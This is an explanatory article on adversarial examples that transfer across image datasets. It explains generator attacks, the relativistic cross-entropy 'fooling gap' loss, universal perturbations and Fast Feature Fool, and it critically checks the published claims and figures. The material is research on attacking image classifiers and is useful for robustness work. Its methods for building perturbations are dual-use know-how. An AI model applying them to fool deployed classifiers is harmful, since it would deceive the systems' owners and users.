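# Attacks on general features and the fooling-gap objective for transferring adversarial examples across datasets

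## What it means for an attack to transfer across datasets

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a picture a score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier predicts a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made such pictures by searching for the barely visible change that most increased a network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, which researchers call transfer.

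Transfer matters because an attacker can seldom inspect the system they want to fool, called the victim. They can, however, download a similar network, called the surrogate, and study it freely. They use the surrogate to alter an image, then submit that image to the victim, with no guarantee that it will work.

The alteration itself, the perturbation, has to stay within a budget. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and the budget ε is the most by which any value may move. In symbols, for a clean picture x and its altered version x′,

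‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

A budget of 10 has been common for a decade, though some work allows 15 or 16. Two attacks are comparable only at the same budget, because the budget strongly affects how many predictions an attack changes. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, ran one older attack directly on VGG-16, a widely used classifier, at several budgets. The attack changed 66.9% of the predicted labels at a budget of 7 and 88.5% at 13.

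Attacks also differ in the access they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim model's parameters. In a query-based attack, he can't read them, but he can send the model images and adjust the attack based on its outputs. A transfer attack uses neither parameters nor queries. Under the usual condition, given in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and sends the victim no queries while building the example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, rule out queries because they are expensive and likely to alert the victim's owner.

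Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* that most transfer experiments train the surrogate and the victim on the same dataset. Even an attacker who sends no queries then knows the victim's list of labels and the image size it accepts, which the owner of a real system might never disclose. In cross-dataset transfer, the attacker doesn't have this information.

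### Three ways to build a perturbation

The oldest approach optimises a perturbation for each picture separately. The attacker computes the surrogate's loss (a number that grows as its prediction gets worse), finds which direction of change in each pixel would raise it, and moves every pixel a small step that way. He then clips the result back into the budget and repeats:

δ ← clip_ε(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ)),

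where δ is the perturbation, α the step size and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Every new picture needs its own run of steps.

An attack can transfer worse when it takes more steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared one step with ten on 1,000 pictures, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Ten plain steps misled the surrogate on 99.6% of the pictures and VGG-16 on 36.5%. A single larger step misled the surrogate on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The ten-step attack had overfitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate, a problem that nearly every transfer method tries to solve.

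A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for all pictures, so applying it takes only an addition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built theirs by going through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a label, they computed the smallest extra push that would change it, added it to the pattern, and cut the total back to the budget. They used 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 10, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on new pictures, depending on the network. The pattern computed on the network VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels of each of the five other networks they tried.

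A generator falls between these two. It is a second neural network that the attacker trains once and that then perturbs any picture in a single pass. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained theirs by feeding its output to a classifier, measuring how badly the classifier did, and adjusting only the generator's parameters. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can produce perturbations in milliseconds. Unlike a universal pattern, the perturbation can vary with the picture.

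A generator learns from a set of images called the attack-training images. These can differ from the images used to train the surrogate, and they need no labels because the surrogate's own predictions can replace them. For example, an ImageNet classifier will return scores for a painting or a comic book page, and a generator can learn to disrupt those scores.

### Which dataset changes

An experiment with a generator involves the attack-training images, the surrogate's training dataset and the victim's training dataset, and an experimenter can change any of them independently. Researchers have used "cross-domain" for all of these changes.

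Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, separate the cases most carefully. In their "standard" setting, all the data comes from ImageNet and only the victim's architecture is unknown to the attacker. In the "strict" setting, the attacker trains the generator on images from outside ImageNet, but still against an ImageNet surrogate. The surrogate itself is trained on other data only in the "extreme" setting, where ChestXNet, a network for chest X-rays, stands in for victims that classify ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues transfer attacks in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to victims that classify small images, house numbers, birds, cars or aircraft. Qin and colleagues use several datasets at once.

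| Experiment | Attack-training images | Surrogate trained on | Victim trained on | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Nakka and Salzmann | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet | Architecture only |
| Strict, Nakka and Salzmann | Paintings, comics or chest X-rays | ImageNet | ImageNet | Attack-training images |
| Extreme, Nakka and Salzmann | Paintings, comics or chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | ImageNet | Surrogate's dataset |
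| ImageNet outwards, Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, birds, cars and others | Victim's dataset |
| Several sources, Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet | The same two | CIFAR-100 | Victim's dataset, with more than one source |

In the strict sense, an attack transfers across datasets if it succeeds against a victim trained on a different dataset from the surrogate. The settings in the last three rows meet this definition, but the "strict" setting does not, despite its name, because the surrogate and the victim are both trained on ImageNet and only the generator is trained without it.

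This is more than a quibble about words. Naseer and colleagues advertise success rates of up to about 99% for generators that learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images, but the figures near 99% come from surrogates trained on ImageNet. One pair of their results makes the difference plain. A generator that learned from paintings against an ImageNet surrogate changed 85.9% of the labels that VGG-19 gave to ImageNet pictures. With the same paintings, the same victim and the same budget of 10, but a chest X-ray surrogate, the figure was 47.1%. (The surrogate's architecture changed too, so the dataset may not account for the whole fall.)

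Recent work mostly describes an attack as transferring across datasets when the victim's dataset changes. *NAT* (2025) uses "cross-model" for 41 architectures trained on ImageNet and "cross-domain" for classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) adds four datasets with broader categories, and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) reserves "cross-dataset" for models trained on different datasets.

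A victim's training can have stages. For example, an engineer who wants a bird classifier may start from a network already trained on ImageNet (its pretraining) and continue training it on bird photographs. The victim's final dataset then differs from that of an ImageNet surrogate, but both models have trained on ImageNet. Datasets can also differ in picture size as well as subject. CIFAR-10's ten classes contain pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ImageNet classifiers usually take pictures of 224 by 224. Qin and colleagues criticize earlier cross-domain work for assuming that the surrogate and the victim accept pictures of the same size.

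### Measuring success

Fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Naseer, Nakka and their co-authors report it. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy after attack, which is the share of perturbed images that the victim model still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

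Attack success rate has no single definition. Qin and colleagues attack only the images that the victim classified correctly, and count the share it then misclassifies. Wang and colleagues count every perturbed image whose predicted label differs from the true one, including those the victim misclassified before the attack.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a victim sees 1,000 clean images and labels 800 of them correctly. The attacker perturbs all 1,000, with these results:

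| Victim's first prediction | Images | Label changes | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 500 |

In the 20 cases in the second row, the perturbation accidentally changed a wrong label to the right one. The fooling rate is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. Accuracy after attack is 50%. The attack success rate is 320 out of 800, or 40%, by Qin and colleagues' definition, and 50% by Wang and colleagues' definition.

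The names of these measures can also be confusing. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the percentage of perturbed images misleading the surrogate that also mislead the victim. If the same attack misled the surrogate on 750 images, and 450 of these also misled the victim, this fooling rate would be 60%.

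Poursaeed and colleagues noted that fooling rate and accuracy are closely related, assuming a classifier that is nearly always right on clean images. If clean accuracy were perfect, the fooling rate would equal both success rates in the worked example, and accuracy after the attack would be one minus that rate. Victim models on other datasets often fall well short of perfect clean accuracy.

For this reason, accuracy after an attack means little without the clean accuracy. In the example, the attack lowered the victim's accuracy from 80% to 50%, a loss of 30 points. If the victim had started at 55%, the same final accuracy would indicate a weak attack. One of Zhang and colleagues' generators left victims on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another dataset of everyday objects, with fairly similar accuracies of 57.4% and 69.5%. But the CIFAR-10 victim had started at 93.8% and the STL-10 victim at 77.6%,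 so the first lost 36 points and the second only 8.

A random-noise baseline measures how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would have done. Suppose that random noise within the same budget changes 180 labels in the invented example, 80 on images the victim first had right and 100 on images it had wrong. Noise alone then has a fooling rate of 18%, so the attack's 44% is an advantage of 26 points. By the success rate of Qin and colleagues, the attack scores 40% and noise 10%. Noise scores higher on the fooling rate because that rate also counts changes on images where the victim was already mistaken, and often unsure. The correction can be large in practice, since noise at a budget of 10 changed about a fifth of the labels in the chest X-ray experiments of Naseer and colleagues.

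### Three proposals for better transfer

Naseer and colleagues propose to widen the fooling gap, which can be measured on the surrogate and does not depend on the victim. The gap is the surrogate's score for the original class on the perturbed image minus its score for that class on the clean image. A successful attack makes the gap negative, and widening it means making it more negative. The usual loss depends only on the perturbed image, while their loss, relativistic cross-entropy, compares the surrogate's scores on both images. They argue that what a generator learns from this comparison does not depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, arguing that any loss computed from the surrogate's final scores risks overfitting to the surrogate's own dataset.

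The alternative is to distort general features, the internal responses that networks trained on different data are thought to share, rather than the final scores. Nakka and Salzmann observe that filters near the input respond to colours and edges, while those near the output respond to whole objects, which vary with the task. Filters in a middle layer respond to features such as texture and look similar across networks. A perturbation that disrupts these responses in the surrogate should disrupt similar ones in the victim, which should then change the victim's prediction, whatever its labels are. An attacker can compute a perturbation for each image separately or train a generator to produce them. The argument depends on how much the networks share, and Nakka and Salzmann found that their generators worked less well when the images used to train them were less like the victim's.

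Qin and colleagues instead train the attack on several datasets and several surrogates, treating each in turn as the unknown victim. They reason that if a perturbation fails on new datasets because it was fitted to only one, training on more should help. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* broadens the source differently, by taking features from a surrogate trained with self-supervision, which uses images without human labels. Training on more datasets requires the attacker to collect more data and models. It also makes attacks harder to compare, because an attack trained on five datasets may beat one trained on a single dataset even if its objective is no better.

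## Maximising the fooling gap between clean and perturbed predictions

When Naseer and colleagues introduced the term "fooling gap" in 2019, they were modifying an existing attack, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. Their main change was to the loss from which the generator learns. (Later papers call the modified attack CDA, as *NAT* does, or CDTP, as Wang and colleagues do.)

### The ordinary generator loss

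A formula called softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities that sum to one. Let a(k) be the surrogate's score for class k on the clean image, a′(k) its score on the perturbed image, and y the original class. The probability of class i on the perturbed image is

p′(i) = exp(a′(i)) / Σₖ exp(a′(k)),

and the cross-entropy is

CE = −log p′(y).

Cross-entropy is close to zero when the surrogate assigns the original class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An attacker therefore wants the cross-entropy to be large.

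Poursaeed and colleagues minimised −log(CE), where CE is the cross-entropy, instead of maximising the cross-entropy directly. Their only stated reason for the logarithm was that it gave good results. They also tried pushing each image towards the class to which the surrogate gave the lowest probability, which worked about as well. At a budget of 10, their generators changed 80.8% of the labels given by VGG-16, 84.1% of those given by VGG-19 and 98.3% of those given by Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. Each generator was tested on the same network it had been trained against.

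Naseer and colleagues objected that a loss computed from the perturbed image alone does not directly encourage a perturbation to transfer. When they described the ordinary approach, they dropped the extra logarithm and had the generator maximise plain cross-entropy. They compared their own loss with this simplified version.

### Relativistic cross-entropy

The new loss first subtracts the clean scores from the perturbed ones. Write the change in each score as d(k) = a′(k) − a(k). Relativistic cross-entropy is then

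RCE = −log [exp(d(y)) / Σₖ exp(d(k))].

It has the same form as cross-entropy, with changes in place of scores. The change for the original class, d(y), is the fooling gap.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) argued that the standard training method is flawed because, as the fakes improve, the discriminator comes to rate almost everything as real, even though half of the images it receives are fake. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead trained the discriminator to estimate the probability that a real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen fake, so that its rating of real images falls as its rating of fakes rises.

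Naseer and colleagues kept the subtraction but used it in a rather different setting. Their "discriminator" is the surrogate, an ordinary classifier that has already finished training. They also compare each perturbed image with the clean image it came from, not with a random one. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of attack-training images.
2. Pass them through the generator, which returns altered images with no limit on the changes.
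3. Clip every pixel so that it lies within the budget of its clean value.
4. Pass the clean and the clipped images through the surrogate and compute the relativistic cross-entropy.
5. Adjust the generator's parameters to raise the loss, leaving the surrogate's parameters as they are, and start again.

The original class y can be the surrogate's own prediction on the clean image. Naseer and colleagues used about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic book images or the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. They went through the paintings or comics ten times when the victim models had no special defence.

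The clipping in step 3 also differs from the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, who scaled down the whole perturbation until its largest value fitted the budget. If a generator's output would change one pixel by 40 and all the others by 8, and the budget is 10, scaling leaves changes of 10 and 2, whereas clipping leaves 10 and 8. Clipping can therefore use much more of the same budget.

The new loss is claimed to force the surrogate to stay confident on clean images while its confidence on perturbed images falls. Comparing the two predictions is also claimed to give the generator a "contrastive" signal that is "agnostic to the underlying distribution" and should carry over from paintings to photographs.

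### The reviewers' objection and the reply

The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* were more impressed by its results than by its explanation of them. One wrote that the paper didn't explain the fundamental reason the loss helps. Another thought the main novelty was applying a known loss to a new problem, and wanted to know which features transfer between kinds of images. This reviewer also noticed that the surrogate labelled every perturbed example shown in the paper "jigsaw puzzle", and wondered whether paintings bias the generator towards that class. The third rated the work low in originality and high in significance. The conference accepted the paper, but its scores were too low for an oral presentation.

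Naseer and colleagues replied with a comparison of gradients, which was their main argument, and some further experiments. They also conjectured that their perturbations probably act on "non-robust features", patterns that help a classifier predict the label but mean nothing to a person.

The gradient of a loss with respect to a score measures how much the loss rises when the score rises slightly. For ordinary cross-entropy, first expand the logarithm:

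CE = −a′(y) + log Σₖ exp(a′(k)).

The derivative of the first term is −1 for the original class and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the second term with respect to a′(i) is exp(a′(i)) / Σₖ exp(a′(k)), which is just p′(i). Together,

∂CE/∂a′(i) = p′(i) − [i = y],

where the bracket is 1 for the original class and 0 otherwise. The same steps work for the relativistic loss, because the clean scores are constants and d(i) changes exactly as a′(i) does. If r(i) = exp(d(i)) / Σₖ exp(d(k)), then

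∂RCE/∂a′(i) = r(i) − [i = y].

An invented example with three classes shows how different the two can be.

| | Original class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Perturbed score | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Change | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gradient of relativistic cross-entropy | −0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The attack has not yet succeeded, since the original class still has the highest score. A negative gradient means that lowering this score would raise the loss. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient's magnitude is small because the surrogate still gives the original class a probability of 95%. Under the relativistic loss, the magnitude is close to its maximum of 1.

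This is because r(i) is proportional to p′(i)/p(i), the probability of a class after the perturbation divided by its probability before. The second class has risen from 0.03% to 4.7%, roughly a 140-fold increase, while the original class has lost only a twentieth of its probability.

Naseer and colleagues concluded from these formulas that the relativistic loss measures a relative change in the prediction and produces larger gradients than cross-entropy, even when the surrogate misclassifies the clean image. They said the larger gradients make training more efficient and the attack stronger. To support these conclusions, they ran ten steps of a per-image attack on 100 random images with VGG-16 and found that both the loss and the gradients were larger with the relativistic version.

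### Checking the argument against the equations

The criticisms that follow come from working through these equations, not from a published critique.

The claim about clean images cannot be right as stated. The surrogate's parameters are fixed during training, and the generator cannot affect its scores on clean images, so no loss can force it to stay confident on them. The clean scores are only constants that alter the weights r(i). In Jolicoeur-Martineau's GAN, by contrast, the discriminator keeps learning, so comparing real and fake images can change how it rates the real ones.

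The same problem is more serious in the targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the victim to predict a chosen class t. Naseer and colleagues trained the generator to minimise the cross-entropy of the perturbed image with respect to t plus the cross-entropy of the clean image with respect to y. The clean term doesn't depend on the generator, so its gradient is zero, and only the ordinary targeted loss, which contains no fooling gap, affects training.

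This complicates a later comparison of the two generators in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021). At a budget of 16 and with VGG-19 as the surrogate, the generators were almost level. On ResNet-50, the 2019 generator pushed 16.2% of images into the chosen class, against 15.8% for that of Poursaeed and colleagues. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the 2019 generator led by 4 to 11 points, depending on the victim. If it was trained with the targeted loss as published, its lead must come from something other than the clean scores, such as the missing logarithm or the clipping. By 2021 the research group had grown critical of both losses, arguing that each relies on the class boundaries of one surrogate, which vary from model to model.

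The untargeted loss also does not measure the fooling gap alone. Suppose a perturbation lowers every score by 5, from (10, 2, 0) to (5, −3, −5). The fooling gap is −5, much wider than the −2 of the worked example, but the relativistic loss is only 1.1, compared with 5.1 in the worked example. The generator widens the gap relative to the changes in the other classes' scores. This is sensible, since lowering all scores equally leaves the probabilities and the prediction unchanged, but it makes "maximising the fooling gap" only a loose description of the objective.

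The claim about larger gradients is true in the case that matters most, though the published sketch of a proof does not establish it. The sketch requires the sum of exp(d(k)) over the other classes to exceed the sum of exp(a′(k)) over the same classes. In the worked example these sums are 21 and 149, so the condition fails even though the conclusion holds. A sounder argument rewrites both quantities, with the sums running over every class except y:

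p′(y) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(a′(k) − a′(y))]

r(y) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(a′(k) − a′(y)) · exp(a(y) − a(k))]

If y is the surrogate's prediction on the clean image, no clean score exceeds a(y). Each extra factor in the second formula is then at least 1, so r(y) is at most p′(y), and the relativistic gradient on the original class is at least as large in magnitude as the non-relativistic one.

If y is instead the true class of an image that the surrogate misclassifies, the result can be reversed. For example, with two classes, the true one listed first, and clean and perturbed scores both equal to (0, 5), the gradient on the true class is −0.99 for cross-entropy but only −0.5 for the relativistic loss. This contradicts the third conclusion of Naseer and colleagues. It doesn't undermine their experiments with paintings, because paintings have no ImageNet label, so y has to be the surrogate's prediction.

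A more basic difficulty is that the size of the gradient may not matter much. Naseer and colleagues trained their generators with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. If every gradient became ten times larger, Adam would take almost the same steps. The per-image attack in their gradient experiment moves each pixel according to the sign of the accumulated gradient, so a uniform increase makes no difference there either.

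How a loss distributes its gradient among different images can matter. The next table gives the gradient on the original class at three stages of an attack on the same invented image. It includes the loss that Poursaeed and colleagues actually used, with its sign reversed so that all three losses are maximised.

| Stage of the attack | Perturbed scores | Cross-entropy | Log of cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy |
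|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change yet | (10, 2, 0) | −0.0004 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Partly there | (8, 5, 0) | −0.05 | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Label changed | (2, 9, 0) | −1.00 | −0.14 | −1.00 |

With plain cross-entropy, an image that already fools the surrogate has about twenty times as much influence on the generator as one that partly fools it, and an untouched image has almost none. The generator therefore learns mostly from images on which it has already succeeded. The relativistic loss distributes influence much more evenly across images. But the logarithm used by Poursaeed and colleagues also removes the imbalance, and even reverses it, without using the clean scores. A generator trained with the relativistic loss could therefore outperform one trained with plain cross-entropy without outperforming the ordinary generator as its designers trained it.

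The two losses also push the other classes up in different proportions. At the start of an attack on the invented image, 88% of the upward push from cross-entropy falls on the second class, the surrogate's runner-up. The relativistic loss pushes equally on both classes other than the original, because no score has changed yet. If runners-up differ between classifiers, the even push may well transfer better. An even push also doesn't require clean scores. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) proposes a "relative cross-entropy", also abbreviated RCE, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes from that of the original class. Its gradient is always 1/K − [i = y]. The relativistic loss has the same gradient at the start of an attack, but a different one once the scores change.

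The claim that the signal does not depend on the data is correct in one narrow sense. The relativistic loss depends only on changes in the scores, so a photograph that the surrogate recognises with confidence and a painting that it hardly recognises yield the same loss if their scores change by the same amounts. But those changes depend on the image and the surrogate, and a perturbation that lowers the score of a painted horse may do little to the score of a photographed one. Experiments are needed to determine whether the generator learns something more general.

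### How much the loss adds

The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Naseer and colleagues changed only the attack's loss. They trained generators on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, then measured the fooling rate on ImageNet photographs for four ImageNet classifiers, each with a different architecture.

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy | Gain in points |
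|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% | 7.7 |
| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% | 6.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 69.32% | 77.81% | 8.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% | 8.8 |

The gain is consistent and large enough to take seriously, but most of the transfer occurred without the new loss. A generator trained on paintings with plain cross-entropy already changed two-thirds of DenseNet-121's labels, while random noise at a budget of 10 changed 17%. The comparison also covers only one surrogate and one set of attack-training images, and it leaves out the logarithm that Poursaeed and colleagues used.

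It does not test the claim about the data distribution either. If the relativistic signal, unlike cross-entropy, is independent of the data, its advantage should be larger when the generator learns from paintings than from ImageNet. Checking this would take four generators, one for each combination of loss and image set. Naseer and colleagues reported all but the one trained with plain cross-entropy on ImageNet. Their other results show that the images used to train the generator still matter with the relativistic loss. With the same ResNet-152 surrogate, replacing the paintings with ImageNet photographs raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 86.95% to 95.40%.

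The supplement also compares the new generators' results with those Poursaeed and colleagues published, for cases where the victim and surrogate are the same model. At a budget of 7, the older generator changed 68.4% of VGG-19's labels, and the new one, also trained on ImageNet, changed 98.71%. The difference is much larger than in the controlled experiment, but the two attacks differ in more than the loss. Some of the difference may come from the clipping, which lets more pixels use the full budget.

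In reply to the reviewers, Naseer and colleagues added an experiment that comes closer to cross-dataset transfer. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500 and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each set. They then built perturbations with both losses and measured how well these transferred to classes outside the surrogate's training set. The relativistic loss reduced the victim models' accuracy more in every comparison.

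The two halves share no classes, and training from scratch rules out shared pretraining. But both halves contain photographs from the same collection, so the experiment changes the labels much more than the kind of image. It also used per-image attacks instead of generators. These attacks follow the sign of the gradient, so larger gradients alone cannot explain the improvement. The result fits better with the idea that the relativistic loss acts more evenly across the classes.

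### The 99% result

In the experiments behind the advertised 99%, only the images used to train the attack come from outside ImageNet, and in the simplest cases the surrogate and the victim are the same network or closely related ones. The table gives fooling rates at a budget of 10 for attacks built with VGG-16. Its last row shows results for the fixed universal pattern of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

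| Attack built with VGG-16 | VGG-16 itself | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, paintings | 99.58% | 98.97% | 47.90% |
| Generator, comics | 99.83% | 99.56% | 58.18% |
| Generator, ImageNet | 99.75% | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| Universal pattern, ImageNet | 78.30% | 73.10% | 63.40% |

VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The paintings generator's fooling rate falls by half on ResNet-152, which was also trained on ImageNet but has a different design. The older universal pattern does better on ResNet-152 than any of the three generators. It also does better when VGG-19 is the surrogate, changing 58.0% of ResNet-152's labels, compared with 53.02% for the best generator.

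Other surrogates gave much better transfer. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the paintings generator fooled VGG-16 on 86.95% of the images, compared with 47.0% for the universal pattern. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a larger budget of 16, its fooling rate was at least 98.9% on three undefended ImageNet classifiers with other architectures, including a version of ResNet-152. The best per-image attack tested reached 59.2% to 75.2% with the same surrogate. Transfer across architectures therefore depends heavily on the surrogate and the budget.

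The results support the narrower claim that a generator can fool an ImageNet classifier without being trained on ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a generator trained on comics did better against ResNet-152 than one trained on ImageNet, although with VGG-19 as the surrogate, the ImageNet generator was about 10 points ahead. The results are much weaker evidence for cross-dataset transfer, as the much lower fooling rates with a chest X-ray surrogate suggest.

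### A later comparison with the ordinary generator

The original experiments used only a few victim models. In 2025, *NAT* compared the two generators on 41 ImageNet classifiers, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. It also tested them on nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, for which it reports accuracy after the attack.

| Victims | Measure | Ordinary generator | Relativistic generator |
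|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | Fooling rate | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| 7 transformers | Fooling rate | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | Fooling rate | 27.2% | 34.2% |
| 9 bird, aircraft and car classifiers | Accuracy after attack | 69.8% | 70.7% |

Convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Transformers relate distant parts of the image to one another, and the hybrids mostly combine the two designs. The relativistic generator has the higher average in all three ImageNet groups, but its lead on the convolutional networks is less than 2 points, compared with 7 to 9 points in the original loss experiment. Results vary widely between individual victims. The ordinary generator fooled DenseNet-121 on 80.9% of the images and the relativistic one on 62.7%, but on RegNet, another convolutional network, the relativistic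 generator fooled the model on 79.8% and the ordinary one on 61.3%.

This was not a controlled test of the loss. *NAT* used the relativistic generator that Naseer and colleagues had released but trained its own ordinary generator, because no public version was available, so the training may have differed in ways other than the loss. Its figure of 52.2% for the relativistic generator on ResNet-152 is at least close to the 52.64% reported in 2019.

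Independence from the data should have helped the relativistic generator most on the bird, aircraft and car classifiers, which were trained on different datasets from the surrogate. Their average accuracy before the attack was 90.8%. The ordinary generator lowered it by 21 points and the relativistic one by 20.

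## Distorting general features one image at a time

Both ordinary and relativistic cross-entropy depend on the surrogate's scores for a fixed list of classes, and the victim may not produce comparable scores. A detector draws a labelled box around each object, and a segmentation network labels every pixel, so neither gives the whole image a single label for an attacker to change. But engineers often build both on top of an ImageNet classifier, so an attack on general features might disrupt them too. Such an attack needs no labels, and the earliest version hardly needed images.

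### Fast Feature Fool

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted to make a universal pattern like that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues without the 10,000 training pictures. They fed the pattern alone to the surrogate and adjusted it to make the surrogate's filters respond as strongly as possible. They expected these spurious responses to overwhelm the useful ones when they added the pattern to a real picture.

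Let mᵢ(δ) be the average response of convolutional layer i to the pattern δ, after the network has replaced negative values with zero. The attacker minimises

−log ∏ᵢ mᵢ(δ) = −Σᵢ log mᵢ(δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10.

Because of the logarithm, doubling one layer's response counts as much as doubling any other's. Adding up the responses instead could let the layer with the largest ones dominate, and Mopuri and Garg found that it produced weaker patterns. They started from random noise and cut the pattern back to the budget after every step. Every 300 steps they also halved it, because pixels stuck at the limit could grow no further. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, this took about two minutes, compared with nearly four hours for the older method. They did use 1,000 held-out pictures to check progress and choose which pattern to keep.

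When each network served as its own surrogate, the patterns changed 47.1% of VGG-16's labels and 80.9% of those from CaffeNet, an early and much shallower network. A follow-up paper, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), lists 77.8% and 93.1% for the older pattern, and 8.6% and 12.9% for random noise. Doing without pictures therefore made the patterns considerably less effective, especially on VGG-16.

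### From ImageNet to Places

Mopuri and Garg also tested cross-dataset transfer in the strict sense, by computing patterns on networks trained on ImageNet and applying them to the same architectures trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The table shows the starting fooling rates on ImageNet and how many points they changed by. The starting rates for the older pattern come from the follow-up.

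| Network | Fast Feature Fool on ImageNet | Change on Places | Older pattern on ImageNet | Change on Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 4.0 points | 77.8% | 18.9 points |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 78.5% | 24.5 points |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 18.6 points | 93.1% | 30.1 points |

(The victim in the last row was AlexNet, which differs slightly from CaffeNet, so the architecture changed as well.)

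Mopuri and Garg concluded that Fast Feature Fool, their pattern made without pictures, was more generic because it wasn't tied to any dataset. Its fooling rate did change less in every row, but it also started lower. If all the rates fell, the older pattern would fool the Places version of VGG-16 on about 59% of pictures, against 43% for Fast Feature Fool. On the other two networks, the older pattern would be ahead by about 4 points and 1 point. These figures therefore don't show that Fast Feature Fool was the stronger attack on Places.

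A second experiment changed only the attack-training images. Mopuri and Garg rebuilt the older pattern for ImageNet networks using images from Places. Its fooling rate was 28.2% on GoogLeNet, half that of Fast Feature Fool, and 73.1% on CaffeNet, about 8 points below Fast Feature Fool. With these two methods, an attacker who lacked images from the victim's dataset did better using no images than using images from another dataset.

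In the follow-up, Mopuri and colleagues identified one reason the original patterns were weak. While the attacker computes the pattern, the surrogate receives values between −10 and 10, but in use the pattern is added to a picture whose values go up to 255. They therefore added random noise with the average and range of real pictures during the computation. This raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 45.5% to 63.1%, and replacing the noise with real training pictures raised it to 77.8%, level with the older pattern. They also found that the relative change the pattern caused in VGG-16's responses to real pictures grew from layer to layer, which fits the idea that small early disturbances accumulate.

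Researchers still use Fast Feature Fool for comparison. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) includes it among the baselines for a newer attack, tested on five ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) applied several universal patterns to eight models on a dataset of textures. The models' average accuracy was 55% under Fast Feature Fool, 67% under the older pattern and 22% under FG-UAP, a more recent attack.

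### Neural representation distortion

A year before their work on the fooling gap, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* that a single pattern computed without using any picture overfits the surrogate. They proposed computing a separate perturbation for each picture and measuring how far it moved the surrogate's internal response from its response to the clean version.

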